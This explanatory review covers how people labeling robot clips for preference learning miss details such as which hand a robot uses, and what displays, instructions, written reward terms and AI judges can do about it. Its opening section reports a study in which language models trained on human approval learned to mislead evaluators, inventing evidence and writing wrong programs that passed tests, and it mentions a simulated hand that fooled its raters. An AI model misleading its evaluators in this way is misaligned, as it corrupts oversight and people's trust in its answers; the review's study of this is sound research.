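| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. With the reward model based on judgments of arguments, evaluators' decisions became less accurate than chance. Evaluators put in no less effort after training, since they still used the full three minutes for questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

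The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. It also wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the students' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the misleading behavior came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

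Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and report two serious problems. The question-answering reward models never saw the passages, and the program cut the passages given to the model being trained so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model can still learn to sound convincing under these conditions, even when it can't find the correct answer.

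The researchers repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer language model, asking it to reason before answering, and supplying the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original result in this setting entirely to the missing text, but the newer model or the added reasoning may also have made a difference. When they kept those two changes and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the training with judgments of arguments, or the programming experiment, in which the program had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions.

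Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the criticism, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues are right that hiding the passage weakens the case against standard training. But an evaluator who can't see which hand the robot uses is much like a reward model that can't see the passage. The experiment is still useful evidence about what training can do when the decisive information is missing, though it doesn't show how often this happens when evaluators can see most of what they need.

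When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, some models almost always chose answer A and others almost always chose B, which looks like drift. The original researchers' starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. There was too little information to tell which answer was right, so training put little pressure on the models to stop favoring one letter, though the arguments could still become more persuasive.

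### Left, right and small movements

None of these studies shows an agent exploiting people's difficulty with left and right or with small differences in movement. The simulated hand exploited a lack of depth information, and the language models exploited people's limited ability to check text. The robots that favored one side had no evaluator's blind spot to exploit. The closest example of a small difference in movement is the walk that was really a run, but people may have noticed that difference.

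Drift seems more likely than exploitation when two behaviors are exact mirror images, because a symmetrical robot gains nothing by using one hand instead of the other. But real robots and workbenches are rarely symmetrical. A tool rack on the right could make the right hand faster, and training would then favor it. Agents have more opportunities to exploit small differences in movement, since letting go slightly early may save time and sliding a foot may take less effort than lifting it. These are predictions from how training works. Testing them would require training agents on evaluators' labels and recording what the agents actually did.

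Repeated training runs could help distinguish drift from exploitation. If chance alone decides which hand the agent prefers, about half the runs should end with each hand. Six runs would all end with the same hand only about 3% of the time. But a shared starting pose or set of demonstrations could also push every run the same way. To test for this, researchers could repeat the runs with the starting pose and demonstrations mirrored. If the preferred hand changes, the starting conditions were responsible. If it stays the same, the reward, the robot's body or its surroundings probably favor that hand.

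## Changing what evaluators see and are asked

Agents drift toward the wrong hand, or exploit a blind spot, when the labels don't reflect a difference that matters. Engineers can keep using human comparisons but change the conditions under which people make them. A clearer display can help evaluators notice and identify a difference. Engineers can also explain in the instructions that the difference matters, and add an "I don't know" option to the answers.

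### Showing the body more clearly

A second camera view helps when the first one hides something, but it can also change what people prefer. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to compare routes a simulated wheeled robot took past obstacles and a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the person's position. People felt more confident in virtual reality than with either video, and said they understood the space better there than in the video from the person's position. The view affected the consistency of their preferences and the behavior of policies trained on those preferences. There was no answer key, so the study can't show which view produced the most accurate labels. Participants found virtual reality more fun, which may have raised their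 ratings.

Camera position affects judgments of intent too. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) found in eight experiments with police video that actions looked less intentional from a body camera than from a dashboard camera, partly because the person acting was less prominent in the picture. A camera on a robot's head has a similar drawback because it shows little of the robot's body, but it gives evaluators the same left and right as the robot. The annotators in *SOMA* still made some errors with this kind of video.

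Coloring the limbs is a more direct remedy. If the robot's left arm is always blue, evaluators can look for the blue arm without working out which way the robot faces. This works only if the color always marks the same side. The red hand in the Bergen drawings doesn't help in this way, because it can be either the left or the right. None of the studies discussed here tested colored limbs on videos of agents, so the benefit is a prediction.

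Clips that play side by side should also be synchronized. The interface in *PAWS* has separate controls for each video. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) added a button that restarts both videos together, which should make differences in timing easier to see. Another option is to lay one clip over the other. An overlay of two mirror-image handovers would show two arms reaching at once, though evaluators would need a label to know which arm belongs to which clip. Neither study measured whether playback controls affect accuracy.

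### Slow motion

Slow motion suits brief events, such as a gripper touching the wrong object. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments with soccer officials. In one, assistant referees judged offside less accurately when the video played faster. In another, referees distinguished fouls from fair play more accurately in slow motion, especially at corner kicks, where many players jostle at once. Slowing an ordinary recording can't reveal a contact that fell between two frames, but a simulator can render the missing frames.

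However, slow motion can change how people interpret an action. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) showed 1,610 people footage of a murder or of violent contact in American football. People who saw the slow version judged the action to be more intentional. The researchers attribute this to a false impression that the person had more time to think (Chicago Booth press release, *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*). They calculated that nearly four times as many juries would vote unanimously for first-degree murder if the jurors had seen the slow version. Telling viewers how much time had really passed did not remove the bias, but showing them both speeds reduced it.

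Results from professional referees are mixed. Spitz and colleagues showed 88 elite referees 60 tackles, half of them at a quarter of normal speed, and the referees gave harsher penalties in slow motion. *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no such consistent shift among 80 English officials. They called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. In slow motion they judged yellow-card offenses less severely and red-card offenses more severely, which made the two easier to tell apart. Differences between the clips may explain some of the disagreement. Spitz and colleagues slowed the same footage, so it lasted about 12 seconds instead of 3. Mather and Breivik kept every clip at six seconds, so their slow clips showed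 less of the build-up.

Evaluators of robots seldom have to judge intent, but they do judge hesitation, care and speed. At quarter speed, a 1.5-second handover takes six seconds. An evaluator would have to divide by four to recover the true duration, and *Time and video speed perception* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether people mentally make this kind of correction. Soccer's rule-makers recommend slow motion for judging facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offense. Robotics projects could likewise play each pair at normal speed first, then offer a slow replay for checking contacts.

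### Highlighting unusual features

Evaluators may overlook a plainly visible difference because they don't know what to look for. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The participants struggled to settle on criteria, missed details such as a slight collision with the table, and lost concentration on a task that one of them called "incredibly tedious".

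Lyu and colleagues then built an interface, FARPLS, that measures 11 features of each run, including collisions, path length, smoothness and the angle of the gripper. Buttons under the videos replay important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can, with a preview image from the camera that shows the event best. A chart shows how one feature varies across all the runs. To choose it, the program calculates

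|x − μ| / σ

for each feature, where x is the value in this run, μ is the average over all runs and σ is the standard deviation. The chart shows the feature with the highest result, which is the one furthest from average. FARPLS also begins with varied pairs, so that people see the range of behavior early. From time to time it repeats a pair, then praises evaluators who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

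In the trial, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used an ordinary side-by-side display. Each labeled 105 pairs, plus 10 repeats.

| | Ordinary display | FARPLS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labeling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Confidence (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically reliable, but those in confidence and effort were not. People with the ordinary display contradicted themselves twice as often but were about as confident. In interviews, all 21 said they had noticed collisions, but 8 had overlooked the gripper's orientation and 14 had overlooked the force of contact, which can't be seen directly in a video.

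The FARPLS trial measured consistency, not accuracy, and Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the labels. FARPLS changed the display, the order of the pairs and the feedback at once, so we can't tell which change helped. Showing people the same chart each time a pair is repeated could make them more consistent even if the chart draws their attention to something unimportant.

FARPLS would also need a feature for which hand the robot used, and even then the chart might not show it. If left is recorded as 0 and right as 1, and half the runs use each hand, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every run is one standard deviation from the mean. One of the 11 other features will usually be further from its mean, and the chart will show that one instead. If only 10% of runs use the right hand, a right-handed run is three standard deviations from the mean, and the chart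 would probably show it. The method is therefore good at pointing out rare behavior but can miss common differences that matter just as much.

### What each answer tells the reward model

When evaluators can't see a difference, what the program learns from them depends on which answers they can choose. The table lists what the program infers about the gap in reward, R(A) − R(B).

| Answer | What the program infers |
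|---|---|
| A is better | The gap is probably positive |
| Equal | The gap is close to zero |
| Skip or "can't tell" | Nothing |
| Slider partway toward A | The gap is about this large |
| Slider all the way to A | The gap is at least as large as the top of the scale |

In a Bradley–Terry model, a tie pulls the fitted scores of A and B together, while skipping the pair leaves them unchanged. Each label moves the gap between their scores in proportion to y − P, where P is the predicted probability that A wins, and y is 1 if the evaluator chooses A, ½ for a tie and 0 if they choose B. Suppose the reward model has correctly learned that the left-handed handover, A, is worth 2 points more than B, so P is 0.88. Another vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, and a tie narrows it with a strength of 0.38. It therefore takes about three correct choices to offset one tie from an evaluator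 who didn't notice which hand was used.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, let evaluators skip pairs because the two clips often looked identical to people in the pairs that the reward models disagreed on most. They thought it unlikely that anyone could accurately compare clips that differed only slightly in the robot's joint positions. They also chose more of the pairs at random, which tends to make the comparisons easier. Skipped pairs still counted toward the total number of questions, since the evaluator had spent time on them. In a test with four users, the trained policies performed well as long as at least about 75% of the labels agreed with the true reward. Hejna and Sadigh did not run the same experiment without the skip option, so its separate effect is unknown.

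Interfaces should offer both "equal" and "can't tell" as answers and explain the difference. "Equal" is right for two useless movements, and it trains the reward model to score neither higher. "Can't tell" is right when the view hides the hand or the clips go by too quickly. Some projects discourage both answers. *PAWS* made evaluators choose a clip, and the volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were supposed to avoid ties and consult the displayed return if unsure. A project that is trying to discover the reward can't display a return.

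Choosing pairs that people can tell apart also helps. *DAPPER* reports that this raised label accuracy by about 20%, and Mu and colleagues compare distinct skills with the same aim.

A slider lets evaluators say how much better one clip is. In Wilde and colleagues' method, the slider runs from −1 to 1, and a position of ψ between the ends means that

R(A) − R(B) = ψβ

where β is the smallest gap for which this person would move the slider all the way. The program estimates β along with the reward. If β is 4, a slider halfway toward A indicates a gap of 2. An ordinary choice would indicate only that the gap is positive.

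Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice that included "About Equal", in studies of 18 and 14 people who taught a robot how to serve a drink. After ten answers, the program predicted people's later slider positions better if it had learned from the slider. But people did not clearly prefer the robot behavior learned from the slider, and they found the three-way choice easier.

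With ordinary labels, the fitted gap doesn't show how much the hand matters. A slider could correct this, but only for people who notice the hand. If 10% move the slider fully toward A and 90% leave it in the middle, the average position is a tenth of the way from the middle to A, and a program that fits the average will give the hand a tenth of its proper weight.

Torne and colleagues ask a separate question about each quality, which would help keep evaluators from overlooking the wrong hand because the movement was smoother. One of their simulated tasks required a robot to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the initial data contained only fast runs to the left peg and slow runs to the right. With separate answers, the program can learn the value of speed and of choosing the correct peg, then look for a run that has both. Across six tasks, the method did better by 38 percentage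 points than methods that used only success or an overall preference.

### Telling evaluators what to look for

For evaluators who can see the hand but have no reason to check it, the most important change is probably to name the difference in the instructions. Soccer viewers in de'Sperati and Baud Bovy's experiments, for example, were much better at detecting an altered video speed when they knew to judge it. The instructions should also say whether "left" means the agent's left or the viewer's.

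Practice with feedback can show whether evaluators have understood what they are being asked. Twenty minutes of it helped veterinary students recognize lameness in a horse's front legs. For the handover, evaluators could practice on a dozen pairs with known answers, filmed from the project's own cameras. Anyone who takes "left" to mean the left of the picture would get nearly every front-view pair wrong, and one correction might be enough to fix the mistake.

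In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) go further and try to make people label clips the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. The Bradley–Terry model normally assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. People may instead compare the quality of the decisions, which the researchers measure by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. In their game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. A clip of the vehicle making a detour for a coin can have a higher total than a clip of it heading straight for the goal but not arriving, even though the second clip shows better decisions.

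The researchers taught everyone the rules and rewards of the game, then tried several ways to shift people's labels toward one standard or the other.

| What changed | People per group | Toward total reward | Toward better decisions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| The screen showed each clip's total or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training with practice and feedback | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
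| The same training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small shift | Could be chance |

For the last row, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternative wordings asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random events, one wording moved people significantly toward a standard it was not designed to encourage.

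Most of these changes also led to better reward models. But when people were trained to compare total reward, their labels fitted the assumed formula more closely than the untrained group's and produced worse reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to poor identifiability, meaning that comparisons of total reward left too much about the reward undetermined.

### When the interface changes the preference

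An interface that influences how people answer may also influence what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people express a preference. Their experiments can't show that the underlying preference stays the same, because participants learned what was valuable from the rules of the game. Evaluators of real robots, by contrast, often have to form an opinion as they watch.

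The handover shows how much the question's wording could matter. The harm from using the robot's right hand comes after the clip ends. Asking about "immediate outcomes" would encourage evaluators to ignore which hand the robot used, since the screwdriver arrives either way, while asking about "decision-making" would encourage them to consider it.

Displays can have the same effect. One FARPLS user said he would turn to power usage when his main criteria didn't separate two runs. He may have already cared about power but lacked the information before, or he may have used it because it was on the screen. The best defense of these interfaces is that no wording or layout is neutral, not even "Which do you prefer?" Researchers could check for unwanted influence by training policies on labels from different interfaces, then asking people who have seen none of the interfaces which policy they prefer.

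Separating facts from values also helps. Painting the left arm blue lets evaluators see which arm moved and leaves the choice to them. Telling them that the left hand is better makes the choice for them, which is appropriate at the workbench, where the mechanic has already decided and the evaluators only apply the rule. It would defeat the purpose of a study that asked which hand people prefer a robot to use.

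### The cheapest fix for the handover

For the left-handed handover, the easiest remedy is to put blue tape on the robot's left arm and tell evaluators, "The robot must hand over the tool with the blue arm, because the other hand has to stay clean." Evaluators then know that the choice of hand matters, and they can identify the correct arm without working out left and right. In a simulator, engineers can recolor the arm and replay the recorded movements instead of collecting new data.

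Even without the tape, the instruction could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If naming the hand raised evaluators' accuracy to the 88% suggested by the Bergen test, three labels would give a 95% chance of a correct majority. Reaching the same chance takes about 270 labels when evaluators notice the hand only a tenth of the time. The tape should reduce the remaining errors, including those of evaluators who confuse the robot's left with their own.

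The other remedies take more time or equipment, or solve a different problem. A second camera needs equipment and more viewing time. Slow motion won't help someone who is thinking of the wrong arm. A skip option excludes bad labels without adding good ones. FARPLS added 39% to labeling time, and someone would still have to program it to measure the hand. FARPLS and the separate questions from Torne and colleagues are more useful than tape in projects where nobody yet knows which differences matter, because tape can only mark a difference that someone has already thought of.

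## Stating or measuring the distinction instead

With blue tape, people must still watch every clip and choose correctly. When engineers already know that the robot must use its left hand, they can tell it directly or have a program check the robot's records to see which gripper held the screwdriver.

### Adding a rule to the reward

A robot's software usually records when each gripper closes, so engineers can add a term for the hand to the reward model they fitted to labels:

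total reward = r̂ + w × h

Here h is 1 at the moment the left gripper passes the screwdriver to the mechanic and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that the engineers choose. When evaluators rarely noticed which hand was used, a smooth right-handed handover scored 0.3 more than a slightly jerky left-handed one. With any w above 0.3, the left-handed handover scores higher.

The term should add to the reward only once. If it did so at every step while the left gripper held the tool, the robot could get more reward by never letting go. If the weight w were very large, the robot would use its left arm even when the mechanic's head was in the way. Engineers can avoid choosing a weight by preventing the right gripper from closing on tools at all, but then the robot can't help when its left arm jams.

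A written term suits the choice of hand because, unlike the elegance of a backflip, it is easy to specify. A project can use labels for smoothness and a written term for the choice of hand.

A person can also demonstrate the handover by steering the robot's left arm. This shows the right behavior without anyone judging a clip, but it doesn't explain why the left arm was used. If the screwdriver always lies on the left, the robot may learn to use whichever hand is nearer. Demonstrations with the tool on both sides would rule out that rule.

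### Why one sentence can be enough

Suppose the engineers don't know which hand the mechanic wants and think both equally likely. The answer is worth one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. A label that is correct with probability p supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is a full bit if labels are always correct, but only 0.007 bits if 55% are correct and 0.00007 if 50.5% are. At those rates, it takes at least 140 or 14,000 labels to supply as much information as one clear statement. If evaluators only guess, each label supplies nothing.

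Telling the robot "Hand over tools with your left hand" also specifies which difference matters. A label for clip A could reflect the hand, the speed, the grip or any other difference between the clips.

However, someone has to think of the rule first. The mechanic knows about the clean hand, but may not think to say "don't let go until my fingers have closed" until a screwdriver has fallen, and nor may anyone else. Comparing clips can reveal such faults because people often dislike a movement before they can say why.

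The wording of an instruction also matters. "Use the other hand" depends on which hand the speaker thinks the robot just used. A mechanic who wants a left-handed handover but mistakes one for a right-handed handover would tell the robot to switch to the wrong hand, whereas "Use your left hand" is correct whatever the mechanic saw.

### Correcting a robot in words

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) compared corrections in everyday language with preference labels. To give a correction, a person watches one run and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove", instead of choosing between two runs.

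The system first has to learn what such sentences mean. The researchers paired recorded runs and matched each pair with a sentence about a difference between them, such as "move faster" if the second run was faster, whether or not anyone would want that. They then trained a model to represent each run as a point and each sentence as an arrow, so that the arrow for "move faster" points from slower runs toward faster ones. Training increases the value of

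ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)

where φ_A and φ_B are the points for the two runs and ψ is the arrow. With new runs and sentences, the arrow pointed the right way about 85% of the time in one simulation and 83% in another.

When a person comments on a run, the program adds the sentence's arrow to the run's point. The new point represents an imagined, improved run, and the program fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the person had preferred this run to the original. The program also ranks the imagined run above those that other sentences would have produced, on the assumption that people mention what matters most to them.

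Ten people tried both methods on a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. They answered 20 queries with each method, and half the people started with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, they scored language feedback 23.9% higher on average. Each language query took 11.3% less time, including typing, probably because people watched one run instead of two. They also gave higher ratings overall to the runs that the program chose after learning from language. Nine people found language feedback time-efficient and only one said this of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for language).

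The 23.9% figure is a survey average from ten people who knew which method they were using, so it measures their experience more than the robot's behavior. The method also depended on measurements the researchers had chosen beforehand. On the real arm, these were the gripper's speed, its distance from the pan and its success in picking up the spoon. Yang and colleagues note that their model can handle feedback only about objects in its training data. For "use your left hand" to work, the recorded runs would have to include both hands, and someone would have to write sentences about them.

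### Choosing which measurements matter

Joint sensors record how an arm moved, contact sensors record what it touched, and motion tracking can follow a body that has no sensors. In the 2017 project, a contact reading could have shown that the simulated hand only seemed to grasp the object.

However, measurements don't show which differences matter. If a robot records 30 joint angles 50 times a second, a 1.5-second clip contains 2,250 numbers, and two good handovers will differ in nearly all of them. Researchers who measured lame horses needed specialists' judgments to decide how much asymmetry counted as lameness.

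A program can check whether evaluators' labels depend on a measured variable. If evaluators choose left-handed and right-handed handovers equally often, they may not care which hand is used or may not have noticed. The program can then display this question: "One clip uses the left hand and the other uses the right. Does that matter?"

Sensors have their own weaknesses. A contact sensor may respond when a gripper only presses against the handle, so a robot rewarded for contact could learn to press instead of grasp. A configuration file that swaps the two arms would reverse every record of which hand was used, but one test movement would reveal the mistake.

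### Asking an AI model to watch

Projects that have only video, or too much video for people to review, can use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Wang and colleagues used one instead of human evaluators to choose the better of two robot videos. Their model compares descriptions of the videos, so if both descriptions say only that the robot delivered a screwdriver, the hand it used can't affect the choice.

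Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, had five video language models grade other models' written answers to questions about videos, on a scale from 1 to 5. As a standard, they used grades from text-only models that received reference answers and debated them. GPT-4o agreed moderately with the standard (weighted kappa of up to 0.60, depending on the type of question). Video-LLaVA gave nearly everything a 4, and its kappa was close to zero. When GPT-4o also received reviews from weaker judges, its agreement fell.

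The study has two limitations for robotics. The judges assessed answers about videos rather than the behavior itself, and a text-only version of GPT-4o took part in the debate, which may have favored GPT-4o as a judge. Other researchers have since tested models directly on left and right, movement, and whether robots succeeded.

### Left, right and the direction of time

The bias toward "right hand" in the *SOMA* tests was widespread, with 35 of the 37 models doing better on right hands than on left ones. Accuracy on left hands ranged from 9.2% to 80.6%, and the gap between hands tended to be smaller in the strongest models. If the only possible answers were the two hands, the models' average scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7, compared with 2.7 for the human annotators. For pairs like A and B, that would mean about 68% correct for an average model and 97% for a person.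 Both figures would probably be lower for a robot filmed from the front. *Human-MME* (2025) also found that every model it tested did poorly with left and right hands and feet, even after ambiguous images were removed. The models did better with eyes and eyebrows.

Models also have trouble naming the direction in which something moves. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed models videos of one object moving left, right, up or down. GPT-4o chose the correct direction 43.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 53.5%, where guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.6% on the simplest videos, but a simple classifier could read the direction from the output of its vision component with 99.8% accuracy, and with about 95% accuracy just before the model answered. The information reached the model's language component, but the model didn't connect it to the right answer.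 Corballis similarly attributed people's mirror-image confusion to recognition instead of perception.

Training on 100,000 videos of simple moving shapes raised LLaVA-Video's score to 99.7% on similar videos, but only to 61.0% on photographed objects moving across real scenes. Lee and colleagues then added a second training target, the object's direction of movement from frame to frame, which they knew exactly because they had generated the videos. This raised the score on the videos with photographed objects to 72.5%.

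Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, studied how vision-language models judge which of two objects is on the left. These models divide an image into small patches and give each one a code for its position. The researchers mirrored these codes and left every pixel unchanged. On 84–93% of questions, three models gave the same answer as they did for a flipped image. Shifting the codes by half the image's width also changed most answers, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the codes. These questions concern left and right in the picture. To identify the left hand of a robot seen from the front, a model must also account for which way the robot faces.

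*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a three-second video was playing forward or backward. People were right 89.2% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 61.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than about 61%, even when given every frame. The comparison somewhat favors people because the researchers kept only videos on which human viewers had largely agreed.

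### Judging whether a robot succeeded

Models do much better when the outcome is obvious. In *TOPReward* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B scored 279 attempts without special training. A randomly chosen success had a 96.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 77% of the time when successes and failures were weighted equally. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model exceeded 60%. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. Cropping the video to the part that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points. Four of the sources included force or sound recordings, but the models received only images and instructions,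 so the test doesn't show how much those recordings would help.

Small differences are even harder to judge. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two frames showed more progress. Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after training on successes and failures of the same robot policy. Gemini 3's low score may partly reflect the labels, because the researchers marked the frame from the successful run as better even near the start, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

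Training on specific robots doesn't always carry over to others. The model in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) scored 95.2% on new attempts by a familiar type of robot. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it separated successes from failures slightly less well than the original model had before this training. In *FailBench*, every specialized judge that the researchers could compare with its original model did worse than that model. Newer general models don't always do better either. In *RoboReward* (2026), the average error in scoring robot videos was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, and 0.89 for GPT-5.2, released that December.

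| Test and score from guessing | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right hand (*SOMA*, October 2026) | 44.3% on left hands, 78.8% on right (average of 37 models) | 92.7% on left hands, 89.8% on right |
| Forward or backward video, 50% (Matta and colleagues, October 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.1%, GPT-4.1 60.1%, GPT-5 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Direction of movement, 25% (Lee and colleagues, May 2026) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B 57.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 53.5%, GPT-4o 43.3% | No score |
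| Robot success, 50% (Navasardyan and colleagues, September 2026) | Gemini 3 Flash 77%, Gemma-4-31B 75%, GPT-4o 69% | No score |
| More progress in one of two frames, 50% (Sudhakar and colleagues, June 2026) | Gemini 3 54.7%, specially trained model 93.6% | No score |

These scores apply to the model versions named, and later models may do better. A project can test its own judge with little effort by using the robot's records to label each clip with the hand the robot used, then checking whether the judge's answer changes when the hand does. It could also train a judge on those clips and use it on videos that have no such records.

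### The network that detects flipped photographs

Software can sometimes detect reflections, despite the poor results on left and right. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to tell ordinary photographs from mirrored ones. They used about 700,000 Instagram pictures of people and made the mirrored versions themselves, so they knew which pictures were mirrored. The network was right 92% of the time on resized pictures, 80% on random crops, and 74% on crops of pictures without text. On a more varied collection of photographs, its accuracy was between 55% and 59%.

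Writing was the strongest clue. Other clues were which side shirts button on, watches on left wrists, and how people hold their phones. The network also used faint traces, invisible to people, of how cameras reconstruct colors and compress images. Lin and colleagues describe the task as difficult for people, and it probably is, but they didn't measure how well people do.

The network detects whether a scene looks reversed, not whether a hand is left or right. Lin and colleagues point out that left and right hands appear about equally often in photographs, so a hand alone gives little sign that a picture is flipped. The same is true of a robot with two identical arms. If researchers made clip B by flipping clip A, a network could tell them apart by the backward writing on a toolbox or by traces from the camera, without using the arms. To test whether software recognizes the hand, researchers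 should mirror the robot's movements and leave the workshop unchanged.

### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

An AI judge can help a human evaluator even if it is less accurate, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose a person labels 88% of handover pairs correctly and an AI judge labels 68% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 64% of the pairs, and 94% of those shared labels are correct. Someone can then check the remaining pairs against the robot's records. But if the AI judge mislabels every pair that the person mislabels, they agree on 80% of the pairs and only 85% of the shared labels are correct, which is less accurate than the person alone.

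AI judges share many mistakes. In *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B were each wrong on about a quarter of the attempts. Both were wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one got wrong, about twice the share expected if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote among the three best models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone in the same test. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have scored about 83%.

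There is less evidence on whether people and AI make the same mistakes, and it varies by task. Both tend to think videos are playing forward. In the human study for Matta and colleagues' test, people misjudged 39% of reversed videos and only 9% of forward ones, while GPT-4o answered "forward" for 87% of all videos. In *R³* (2026), where people and AI models graded another model's responses, one AI judge disagreed with the human majority only on cases that people also found ambiguous. A second opinion from these models would add little on the hardest cases.

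People's and models' mistakes may differ more on left and right. Most models lean toward "right hand", while people looking at clear pictures hardly do. But silhouettes could mislead both, and neither can see a hand outside the picture. None of these studies compared people's mistakes with a model's on the same left–right clips. Until a study does, the robot's gripper record is a safer second source than another judge of the same video, because a bad camera angle can't affect it.
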